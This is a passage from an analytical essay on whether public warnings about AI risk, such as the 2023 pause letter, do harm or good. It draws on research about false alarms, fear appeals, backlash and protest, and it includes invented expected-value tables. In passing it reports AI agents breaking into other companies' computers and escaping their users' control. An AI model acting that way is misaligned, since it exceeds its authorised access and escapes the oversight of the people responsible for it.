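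The best evidence would come from the "Pacing the Frontier" organisers. Their first drafts would show whether they started from the pause letter's wording, and their invitations would show whether they told colleagues that the new statement was different from the letter. A draft from before 21 July would also show how much the Hugging Face break-in changed their plans.

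## What harm can an unheeded warning do?

Proving that the pause letter did harm is as hard as proving that it did good. Critics say warnings like it do six kinds of harm. The best evidence is for the claim that they speed up the race they were meant to slow. The evidence that they cost their authors credibility or make people give up is weaker and comes mostly from other subjects. The evidence for political backlash consists largely of hostile remarks. Hardly anyone has tested whether warnings help to sell AI or divert effort from achievable demands.

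A warning's demand can fail without its prediction failing, and vice versa. The labs refused to pause in 2023, but their refusal isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is. Berg's colleagues got their moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, and the danger turned out to be small. So if a warning does harm when its prediction seems not to come true, it can do that harm even when everyone obeys it.

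### Speeding up the race

Anyone who says that a technology could destroy civilisation is also saying that it is powerful, and some listeners will want it for themselves. In the summer of 1939, after failing to persuade physicists to keep their work on chain reactions secret, Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had taken over. Szilard now wanted the government to speed up American research.

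Roosevelt responded to Einstein's letter by setting up a committee, but its first grant was only $6,000. The serious effort began about two years later, after British scientists reported that a bomb was practicable, so the letter probably did less to speed up the bomb than its fame suggests. Germany never came close to building one. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

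Sam Altman reasoned much as Szilard had. In May 2015 he told Elon Musk, in an email that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it seems like it would be good for someone other than Google" to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Musk gave a similar reason for his company xAI in July 2023. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well.

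Years of writing about AI risk helped persuade Musk that the technology mattered enough to build. He registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, nearly two weeks before the date on the pause letter, so the letter did not cause him to found the company.

That writing also helped other companies get started. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. Altman wrote that February that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he knew how that decision was made. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page record of Dario Amodei debating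 AI risk strategy with Yudkowsky in October 2013, more than seven years before Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.

So people who took the danger seriously helped to found or fund three of the leading labs. It is much harder to say how much this sped up AI. Neural networks were improving anyway, and researchers at Google invented the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, for reasons unrelated to extinction. But OpenAI turned that design into ChatGPT, which started the commercial race. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept similar models in-house for another year or two. Defenders of these founders argue that somebody would have built the technology eventually, and that it is better for worried people to lead. Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators into Anthropic is some evidence for their view.

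In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, argues that people who announced that AGI was near gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the nation's survival depended on chatbots. He thinks this may partly explain why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, fought so hard with Anthropic over military uses of its models, but he offers no document showing what Hegseth had read. Marcus also complained that the warnings had oversold weak systems, which is less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have broken into other companies, as they did in the summer of 2026.

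A warning can advertise a technology's power whether or not anyone heeds it. An author who says that AI will decide the future, and also that nobody will stop building it, gives readers a further reason to build it themselves. Altman and Musk both decided to build AI because they thought nobody could stop it.

### Losing credibility

The town of Carnation, Washington, lies downriver from a dam whose warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told the science magazine Nautilus that she no longer trusts the siren, and that if it sounded again she would probably panic and then wait to find out whether the danger was real.

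Researchers who study weather warnings have not settled how common her reaction is. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) studied the question in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewing people within a month of severe storms. About three quarters of American tornado warnings at the time were false alarms, meaning that no tornado touched down in the warned area before the warning expired. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of acting.

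People didn't seem to know how often their local warnings were wrong. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. Those who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about their result, since earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had mostly found no effect.

Later studies disagree with them and with each other. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people in the southeastern United States protected themselves, and that those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to do so. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people on the Japanese island of Kyushu, found that those who thought false alarms were common were less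 likely to evacuate, though this link was weaker among people who felt relieved after false alarms.

A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence of a modest effect. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes participants deciding whether to salt roads, using advice based on the chance of ice. They trusted the advice less and followed it less often when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. Telling them the probability of freezing raised both trust and compliance.

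A scientist who says nothing about a danger that then arrives can lose credibility too. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked lower trust in the National Weather Service to tornadoes it had failed to warn about as well as to false alarms.

A tornado warning proves right or wrong within the hour, and the same office will soon issue another. The pause letter gave no date for a catastrophe, so nobody can say that its date has passed. Even when a warning has a date and the date passes safely, that may be only weak evidence against the person who gave it. Suppose an expert gives a catastrophe a 5% chance in the next ten years and a sceptic gives it 0.1%. If nothing happens, someone who trusted them equally at the start should now favour the sceptic by only about 51 to 49, because both thought a safe decade very likely. If the expert had said 90%, the same person should favour the sceptic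 by about 91 to 9. An author who predicts a near-certain catastrophe by a particular year therefore risks far more credibility than one who gives a low probability.

People don't judge warnings this way, and those who might give one know it. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 people. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They were less willing to warn society under their own names than anonymously (4.56 against 5.25 on a seven-point scale). In another, 500 AI researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely disaster than for warning of a likely but smaller harm, even though they were told that preparing for each was equally important.

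Their worry was justified. Caviola and colleagues found that even judges and lawyers thought a warning less justifiable if the harm did not occur. Stating the probability reduced the blame, and people were more willing to warn once others had done so. The studies mostly used imagined situations, so they show what people expect and how they judge a short story, not what happened to real experts' careers. But they suggest that if the public ridicules one person for a warning, the next may never speak, and this harm would be almost invisible.

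Scientists may also lose credibility by entering politics, whether or not their predictions come true. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) studied the Twitter posts of 98,000 scientists and then showed members of the public invented profiles of scientists. People found politically neutral scientists the most credible. An open letter that asks governments to halt an industry is hard to present as neutral.

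There is little sign that the pause letter's failure made Americans trust later warnings about AI less. Worry about AI rose in the three years after the letter, at least among liberals. Being ignored does not in itself damage a warner's credibility the way a false alarm does. But if no harm follows, the warner was either wrong or lucky, and cannot credit precautions that nobody took.

### Giving up

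Frightening people can make them talk about a problem without making them work on it. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries for *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). One message, a gloomy account of what climate change would do, raised people's willingness to share information on social media by 12%, more than any other. The researchers also offered people a dull task, searching pages of numbers for those that fitted a rule, and a tree was planted for each page they finished. People who read the gloomy message did less of this task than a control group.

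Several of the other messages also reduced tree planting, and none increased it, so the reduction may not mean that despair makes people idle. People had already put time and effort into the message before they reached the task, and some may just have been tired. Sharing is also useful if the aim is to get an issue talked about, which is what many signatories of the pause letter wanted.

Older research on *fear appeals*, messages meant to frighten people into protecting themselves, is more encouraging. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers and found that fear appeals usually worked, with an average effect of about 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they told people what to do, and the team found no circumstances in which they backfired. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues were more sceptical in 2013, after looking only at experiments that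 varied both the threat and people's sense that they could do something about it. In those experiments, the threat changed behaviour only when that sense was strong.

In a small experiment at Yale in the 1960s, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. They also gave some students something to do about it, with a campus map marking the health centre and a suggestion to plan when they would go. Of these students, 28% got vaccinated, compared with 3% of the rest. Students who got the more frightening booklet were no more likely to get vaccinated than those who got the milder one.

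Warnings about AI start from a worse position than most health campaigns. A tetanus shot takes ten minutes and protects the person who gets it, but no private citizen can do anything comparable about superintelligence. If the author also says that the warning will fail, the reader learns of a large threat and gets no reason to act on it. A refusal can discourage readers further by showing that even famous people asked and got nothing. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes another cause of despair, which is that people who fear AI believe the companies' boasts about how fast it is improving. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this made people give up after 2023, and the growth of PauseAI shows that some people took action instead.

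### Giving opponents a target

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) explains that he meant the fear that one company's model would dominate the others, whereas five American companies were competing closely. The pause letter's signatories had complained of a race between companies, which is much closer to what Sacks was praising, and their letter had not predicted a monopoly. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, his colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and said that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

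By November, people who warned about AI were being accused of conspiracy rather than error. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires. He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But people in the two countries differ in many ways besides their exposure to American charities. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about philanthropy, replied that people mostly worried about cheating, bias and jobs, while the billionaires had other main concerns. By January 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Sacks equated calls for better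 safety infrastructure with abandoning the race for AI dominance.

Officials did use the warnings to argue against regulation, but it is harder to show that this did any harm. An administration that wanted light regulation to beat China would have opposed new rules even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. In July 2025, a few weeks before Sacks announced that the doomers were wrong, 99 senators voted to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws.

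Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, uses that vote in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* to argue that campaigners should be careful. He published the essay two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He thought the senators had struck down the ban because they believed ordinary voters opposed it. If safety groups had spent the previous year building a movement among those voters, the ban's supporters could have called the opposition *astroturf*, a paid imitation of a grassroots campaign. Legislators would then have discounted even the people who had objected of their own accord.

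Leicht also expected a movement to get stuck on old demands. Members who join for a specific demand may see any change as betrayal, but useful AI policy changes with the technology. A movement built around pausing at GPT-4's level, or around a limit of 10²⁵ training operations, would by then have been defending something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. He predicted that people angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies would take over such a movement. He also thought that because few people know much about AI safety, they would judge its experts by its loudest protesters. He preferred groups with a narrow cause, such as Encode, a youth organisation that had paired AI policy with laws against child abuse images.

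Some of this looks right a year later. The data-centre votes, the strongest popular action against AI in 2026, were not about extinction, but they happened without anyone capturing a safety movement. The demands may also be less rigid than Leicht feared, since the EU wrote the 10²⁵ threshold into its AI Act but gave the Commission power to change it. Sacks made the astroturf accusation when there was hardly a mass movement, by pointing at research institutes and their donors, so staying off the streets would not have protected them from it.

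The people who disagree about protest mostly argue from examples. The LessWrong essay argued that PauseAI's small demonstrations might do serious damage, because many people would first hear about the danger from "those crazy fringe protestors". A PauseAI organiser replied in the comments that the fear of backfire was baseless and that large protests grow from small ones. Another commenter remembered German protests that had started large. None of them had data on what the public thought after seeing a PauseAI march.

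A warning can provoke backlash whether or not anyone heeds it. Opponents usually fight hardest against a demand that might succeed, as they did against California's SB 1047, while a forecast that seems to have failed only gives them something to quote.

### Selling the product

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". Critics repeated the accusation in September, over Evan Hubinger's post about the risk of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took the post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

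The fairest version of the charge is that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He points out that investors have put enormous sums into AI and need to believe it is extraordinarily powerful. If it can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds the older complaint that such warnings distract from present harms.

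Alexander's reply is mostly about motives. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, so people with nothing to sell are evidently worried too. Several company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies, as Amodei's 2013 debate with Yudkowsky shows. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic.

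This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the fear is invented, but not to Serazio, who already accepts that it may be real. It also strengthens the acceleration charge, because better evidence that Amodei believed in the danger in 2013 makes it clearer that his belief did not stop him from building the technology.

People who discuss whether the warnings sell anything are guessing. 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report of a discussion among editors at the American site TechCrunch, records two views. Kirsten Korosec thought stories of dangerous models might unintentionally show off the models' ability and lead investors to pay more. Sean O'Kane thought the recent break-ins looked more like companies losing control of their models than like publicity. Nobody appears to have checked whether AI companies gained customers or value after prominent warnings, or compared how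 business buyers respond to a product with and without a warning.

Warnings from people outside the companies may also serve the companies' interests. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of opinions about AI, lists ways that talk of extinction could benefit technology firms, such as making their products seem sophisticated and keeping regulators away from lesser systems. It also notes the worry that well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests by accident. This suspicion does some harm because it makes real alarms easier to dismiss. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), a campaigner against AI tells readers not to believe insiders such as Coxon. The campaigner says there is no evidence that AI is improving itself, although Anthropic had disclosed four months earlier that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

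This harm depends more than any other on the demand failing. If governments had banned larger models in 2023, the letter would have done little to advertise them.

### Effort that could have gone elsewhere

A campaigner who spends a year asking for a halt can't spend that year asking for incident reports. This does harm if the smaller demand would have passed, but the harm is very hard to observe because it consists of laws that weren't passed and research that wasn't done.

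An open letter takes little work, and the Future of Life Institute's doesn't seem to have displaced its lobbying on the AI Act or its more modest policy recommendations. MIRI's move from research to public communication is a better example of warnings displacing other work, since whatever its researchers would have found is lost. But if MIRI was right that the research was unlikely to succeed, it gave up little.

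Judging by Leicht's argument, the harm could grow. Transparency rules and whistleblower protections are achievable, but they don't draw large protests. An organisation that wants a crowd needs a bigger demand, and it has to keep making that demand to hold the crowd. This could pull money and staff away from dull bills that might pass.

The public's attention appears to be less limited than critics assume. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction did not distract readers from present harms. The autumn of 2026 provided a less controlled test. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views in September, when talk of extinction was widespread, but eight weeks later Americans were still voting against data centres because of their electricity bills.

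## When is such a warning worth issuing?

An author can weigh up a warning by multiplying the chance of each effect by how good or bad it would be, then adding the results:

expected value = (chance × value of direct success) + (chance × value of each indirect effect) − (chance × cost of each harm)

Each chance includes only what the warning adds, so a letter that raises a law's chance of passing from 40% to 50% counts for ten percentage points.

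The following calculation is for an imaginary letter that asks every leading lab to halt for six months. All the numbers are invented, and the halt is assigned a value of 100.

| Effect | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs halt (direct success) | 0.01 | 100 | +1.0 |
| Regulation passes | 0.10 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Safety research starts | 0.05 | 4 | +0.2 |
| The authors lose credibility | 0.15 | −6 | −0.9 |
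| The race speeds up | 0.02 | −30 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | +0.2 |

The letter is barely worth publishing, because the total would fall to −0.1 if the chance of losing credibility were 20% instead of 15%. Researchers disagree about whether false alarms reduce trust much at all, so nobody can say with confidence which percentage is closer to the truth.

More than half of the expected benefit comes from the 1% chance of a halt. Without that chance the total is −0.8, so for an author who is certain of a refusal, the warning is worth issuing only if its indirect benefits are larger, or its harms smaller, than assumed here.

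Someone who thinks a halt might prevent human extinction will object that 100 is far too low a value for it. At 10,000, the 1% chance of a halt is worth 100, and most of the other rows hardly matter. But on that view a faster race would bring extinction closer, so the harm assigned to it should rise too. If it also rises a hundredfold, that row comes to −60, and the answer depends almost entirely on whether the letter is more likely to stop the race or to speed it up.

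A positive total isn't enough either, because the authors could use their reputations and time for something else. If they could instead ask for compulsory incident reports, with a 10% chance of a success worth 12 and expected harms of 0.3, the total would be 0.10 × 12 − 0.3 = 0.9, compared with 0.2 for the halt. The halt would need a 1.7% chance of success to match that, and hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 1.7% chance.

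Past campaigns give a rough starting point for these guesses. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a study of 98 issues in Washington, found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and failed campaigns. Few lobbyists ask for anything as drastic as halting an industry's main work, so the chance of a halt should be well below 40%, but these figures can't show how far below.

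### When different people can do both

One group could publish the letter while another lobbies for incident reports. If neither affected the other, the combined total would be 1.1. If the letter makes incident reports look moderate and raises their chance of passing from 10% to 12%, the total rises to about 1.3. If opponents lump the two groups together and the chance falls to 8%, the total is 0.86, slightly worse than lobbying for incident reports alone. With these numbers, the letter does more harm than good if it lowers the other group's chance by more than about 1.7 percentage points.

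The experiments on radical flanks don't show which of these is more likely, because they didn't measure a bill's chance of passing. The groups may also compete for the same donors, in which case they aren't really free to do both.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues for modest demands in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He spends most of his time on cheap measures that AI companies could take to reduce risk, and on getting them to spend a little more. He calls people who work this way moderates, and he calls people who campaign for costly restrictions, such as those at PauseAI and MIRI, radicals.

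Shlegeris argues that the two kinds of work affect a person's judgement differently. Company staff know the subject well, so they notice if he bluffs, and he expects to change his mind when he talks to them. Politicians and the public know much less, so radicals spend their time working out what will get attention, and they benefit from sounding confident. Shlegeris can also make a specific request and see whether the company does it, so he has some way to check a guess like the 10% above, which people who publish open letters rarely have.

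Shlegeris doesn't claim that this makes the moderates' strategy right. He agrees that moderates can become too friendly with the companies, and he is excited about many radical projects. He works as a moderate mostly because he and Redwood are better suited to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the replies that people who want to seem moderate end up believing moderate-sounding things. One of his examples was a forecast of AGI in about 2050, which was popular around the funder Open Philanthropy in 2021 and now looks much too late. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky was criticising moderate *beliefs*, whereas Shlegeris was recommending a moderate *strategy*. Shlegeris could think extinction quite likely and still spend his time asking for better monitoring.

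PauseAI thinks politicians have already heard good arguments about AI but don't act on them because voters aren't asking them to (da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group she agreed but wanted more public support.

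They ask for a pause partly because a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand" and can't rally behind a list of hedged policies. They would drop the pause if something better came along, and they expect an organised public to help any serious safety law, including a modest one. They leave it mostly to others to brief politicians and draft the laws. They also think the movement has to exist before a crisis, because the chance to act may pass before anyone could build it.

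PauseAI's argument draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought protesters influence politicians by appearing worthy, united, numerous and committed. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested this on 269 Belgian politicians, who each watched two invented television reports about a demonstration for fairer treatment of asylum seekers. When the report described more than 5,000 protesters instead of about 500, the politicians found the issue more important, agreed more with the protesters and were more inclined to act, each by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Showing protesters with one message instead of several had a similar effect.

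These effects are small compared with the influence of the politicians' existing views. Wouters and Walgrave's model predicts that the most sympathetic kind of politician would rate the issue's importance at 9.4 and the least sympathetic at 3.0. The politicians also answered immediately after watching, and reported only what they would consider doing. The result supports PauseAI's decision to have a single demand, but it doesn't show that the demand should be a pause, since these protesters wanted only a clearer and more humane asylum procedure. PauseAI's largest protest, with about 300 people, was smaller than even the small demonstration in the experiment.

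Research on real protests is easy to quote selectively. *CEF Literature Review April 2026*, from Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for climate activism, cites a 2009 study by Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule as evidence that environmental protests led to more congressional hearings. Wouters and Walgrave list the same study among those that found little or no effect from frequent protest.

PauseAI was also asking for money. It wrote that it had run on less than $600,000 since 2023 and would run out of money in October 2026. In the comments, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. This gives some support to Anton Leicht's prediction that people with other grievances would take over such a movement.

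The choice between Shlegeris's approach and PauseAI's depends mainly on why a safety measure hasn't been adopted. If a company would adopt it once somebody competent explained it, private persuasion takes less effort than a public warning and causes almost none of the harm. If the measure would make the company lose its lead, a good explanation probably won't be enough, and somebody has to change what governments are willing to impose.

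### Choices that evidence can inform

Authors can reduce some of the harms by how they word a prediction. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe. Their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), reports that they found 79 going back to 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date, and those forecasts turned up more often in internet searches than the rest, so an author who admits uncertainty probably gets less attention.

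A collection of apocalyptic forecasts was bound to contain only failures, because nobody would be left to collect one that came true, so it provides little evidence of how good the forecasters were. Rode and Fischbeck also seem to have argued that missed dates damage trust without measuring the effect. But other experiments support the same conclusion. In the study of road-salting decisions, adding a probability raised trust, and in another experiment, stating one reduced the blame people put on a mistaken warner.

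For the imaginary letter, losing some attention would be worthwhile. If admitting uncertainty made every effect a third less likely but halved the remaining risk to credibility, the total would rise from 0.2 to about 0.4. Rode also advises people to earn trust with small predictions before making big ones. An author who fears that AI agents will escape human control within ten years could also predict the number of smaller break-ins in the next two.

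Signing as a group makes it easier to speak up. Caviola and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to warn alone, and more reluctant to warn about a speculative risk. Both conditions apply to a lone researcher worried about superintelligence. But a group can look more united than it is. Rode and Fischbeck think that climate scientists' desire to appear unanimous may have made the dangers sound more serious while making the scientists less believable. The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" let signatories add public comments, so readers can see where they differ and no one has to warn alone.

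The value of a warning also depends on what power its signatories have. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a complaint about the 2023 letters, from Meredith Whittaker among others, that some of the leading signatories ran AI companies and could have paused by themselves. An executive can partly answer this by making a sacrifice alone or by stating exactly what the company would do if its rivals agreed. A commenter on thezvi's post thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on the employees' own managers, as in 2023, when OpenAI's staff demanded that the board bring back Sam Altman. The lab employees who signed in July 2026 addressed the US government, which doesn't depend on them in the same way. This is only one example, but it is a good reason to ask what the recipient of a letter stands to lose by ignoring it.

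If the authors also have a smaller request, Cialdini and colleagues' door-in-the-face experiments suggest it is better to hold it back until someone has refused the large one. The experiments are weak evidence about legislators, though, and a legislator who wants to act quickly may find it more useful to have both requests in one document.

### Choices that rest on judgement

Nobody seems to have tested how specific a call for restraint should be. Paul Berg's colleagues named two types of experiment before the Asilomar meeting, and any biologist could tell whether a laboratory was doing one. Such a specific demand is easy to obey and check, but it can go out of date quickly. By 2026, a permanent ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have covered many ordinary chatbots. An author could put the purpose in the letter and the technical limits in an annex, and update the annex every year.

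An author can also ask for restraint only if a certain condition is met. "Pacing the Frontier" came close by asking for the tools to slow down later. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is today can sign such a request, and if the danger never appears, nobody will have halted anything needlessly. But wording that attracts more signatures may be less clear. Nate Soares wanted the statement to say that society may need "the option to stop". thezvi preferred Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories.

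Companies can easily agree to a conditional demand and later deny that anything has triggered it, so the condition should be something outsiders can see. For example, in 2025 an author could have asked any company whose model broke into another company's computers to stop training for 60 days. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, and OpenAI halted some training for two weeks. If a thousand people had already publicly signed that demand, two weeks might have looked too short.

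Timing involves the most guesswork. People who speak early may ask for rules about things that don't exist yet. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* makes this point about the policy window that opened in 2022, which invited attempts to regulate future dangers such as AI agents that could deceive or escape their users. Agents have since escaped, so the worry was justified, but anyone writing rules in 2023 would have struggled to make them fit the agents of 2026.

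Waiting for a crisis is risky too, because the opportunity to act on one is brief. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, complains that people who expect a shock to change AI politics are often vague about what the shock will be and so prepare badly for it. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues that campaigners win supporters through petitions and hard conversations, and shouldn't count on a frightening accident to win them. One reader suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead, which wouldn't require campaigners to hope for an accident.

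An author can also speak early and then repeat the warning when a policy window opens. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, planned for this. Its strategy, according to a comment on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, was mainly to get legislation ready, talk to people about it and prepare for a crisis. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* similarly advises individuals to plan in detail what they would do if AI policy suddenly became the most important issue in the world. It's less clear what they should say then. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, found very little work on how to communicate during a policy window, even in fields outside AI.

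A window may be open in the United States as of early December 2026. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* forecast a brief window right after the November midterms, followed by political chaos once the primaries began. Dario Amodei and OpenAI both published proposals for limits on AI on 30 November. That timing fits the forecast, but the year's security incidents could also explain it.

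### Deciding in advance how to judge a warning

The labs had already carried on by the time Musk and Tegmark said they had never expected a pause. A forecast written down before publication would have been more convincing. Authors who worry that announcing a 1% chance of success will discourage their supporters can leave the forecast with someone they trust, who publishes it a year later.

PauseAI has gone further than most groups in saying what would count as failure. Da Rui and Fournes list ways the movement could go wrong, most with an early sign to look for and a planned response. One sign is news coverage that describes the group as Luddite. Another is any violent faction attaching itself to PauseAI, in which case the group would publicly break with it. They admit it is hard to observe whether PauseAI is taking money from better projects, so they plan to check whether its donations come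 from the same pool of funds. The list gives no numbers or dates, so a supporter could always say that the coverage wasn't bad enough yet. It also covers only failures.

The authors of the imaginary letter could do better by writing down something like this before they published it. The thresholds are again invented.

| Effect | Sign to look for | Deadline | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
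| Opinion | Support for a halt is 5 points higher among people whom a pollster tells about the letter | One month | People in the same poll who hear nothing about it |
| Regulation | The drafter of a new law confirms using the letter's annex | Four years | Drafts that were circulating before the letter |
| Research | A funder's minutes mention the letter when the board approves a programme | Two years | Programmes already under discussion |
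| Lost credibility | Trust in the signatories falls 5 points more than trust in similar scientists who did not sign | One year | Trust in both groups before the letter |
| Faster race | A founder or official gives the letter as a reason to build | Two years | Plans that existed before the letter |

The comparisons matter as much as the signs because without them authors can take credit for things that were already under way, as the Future of Life Institute did with UNESCO's ethical framework.

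Four years is a reasonable deadline for getting a law passed. *Lobbying and Policy Change* found, according to a Progressive Policy Institute review, that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two. The study followed issues for only four years, so some campaigns that looked like failures may have succeeded later. But an author who expects dangerous AI within two years can't wait four to learn whether letters work, and should also choose an earlier sign of progress, such as a legislator introducing a bill based on the annex.

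An author who watches for several good signs will often see one by luck. If each of the three good signs in the table had a 20% chance of appearing without the letter, the chance of at least one appearing would be 49%. The authors should therefore say beforehand which sign matters most to them, and afterwards report the ones that never appeared.
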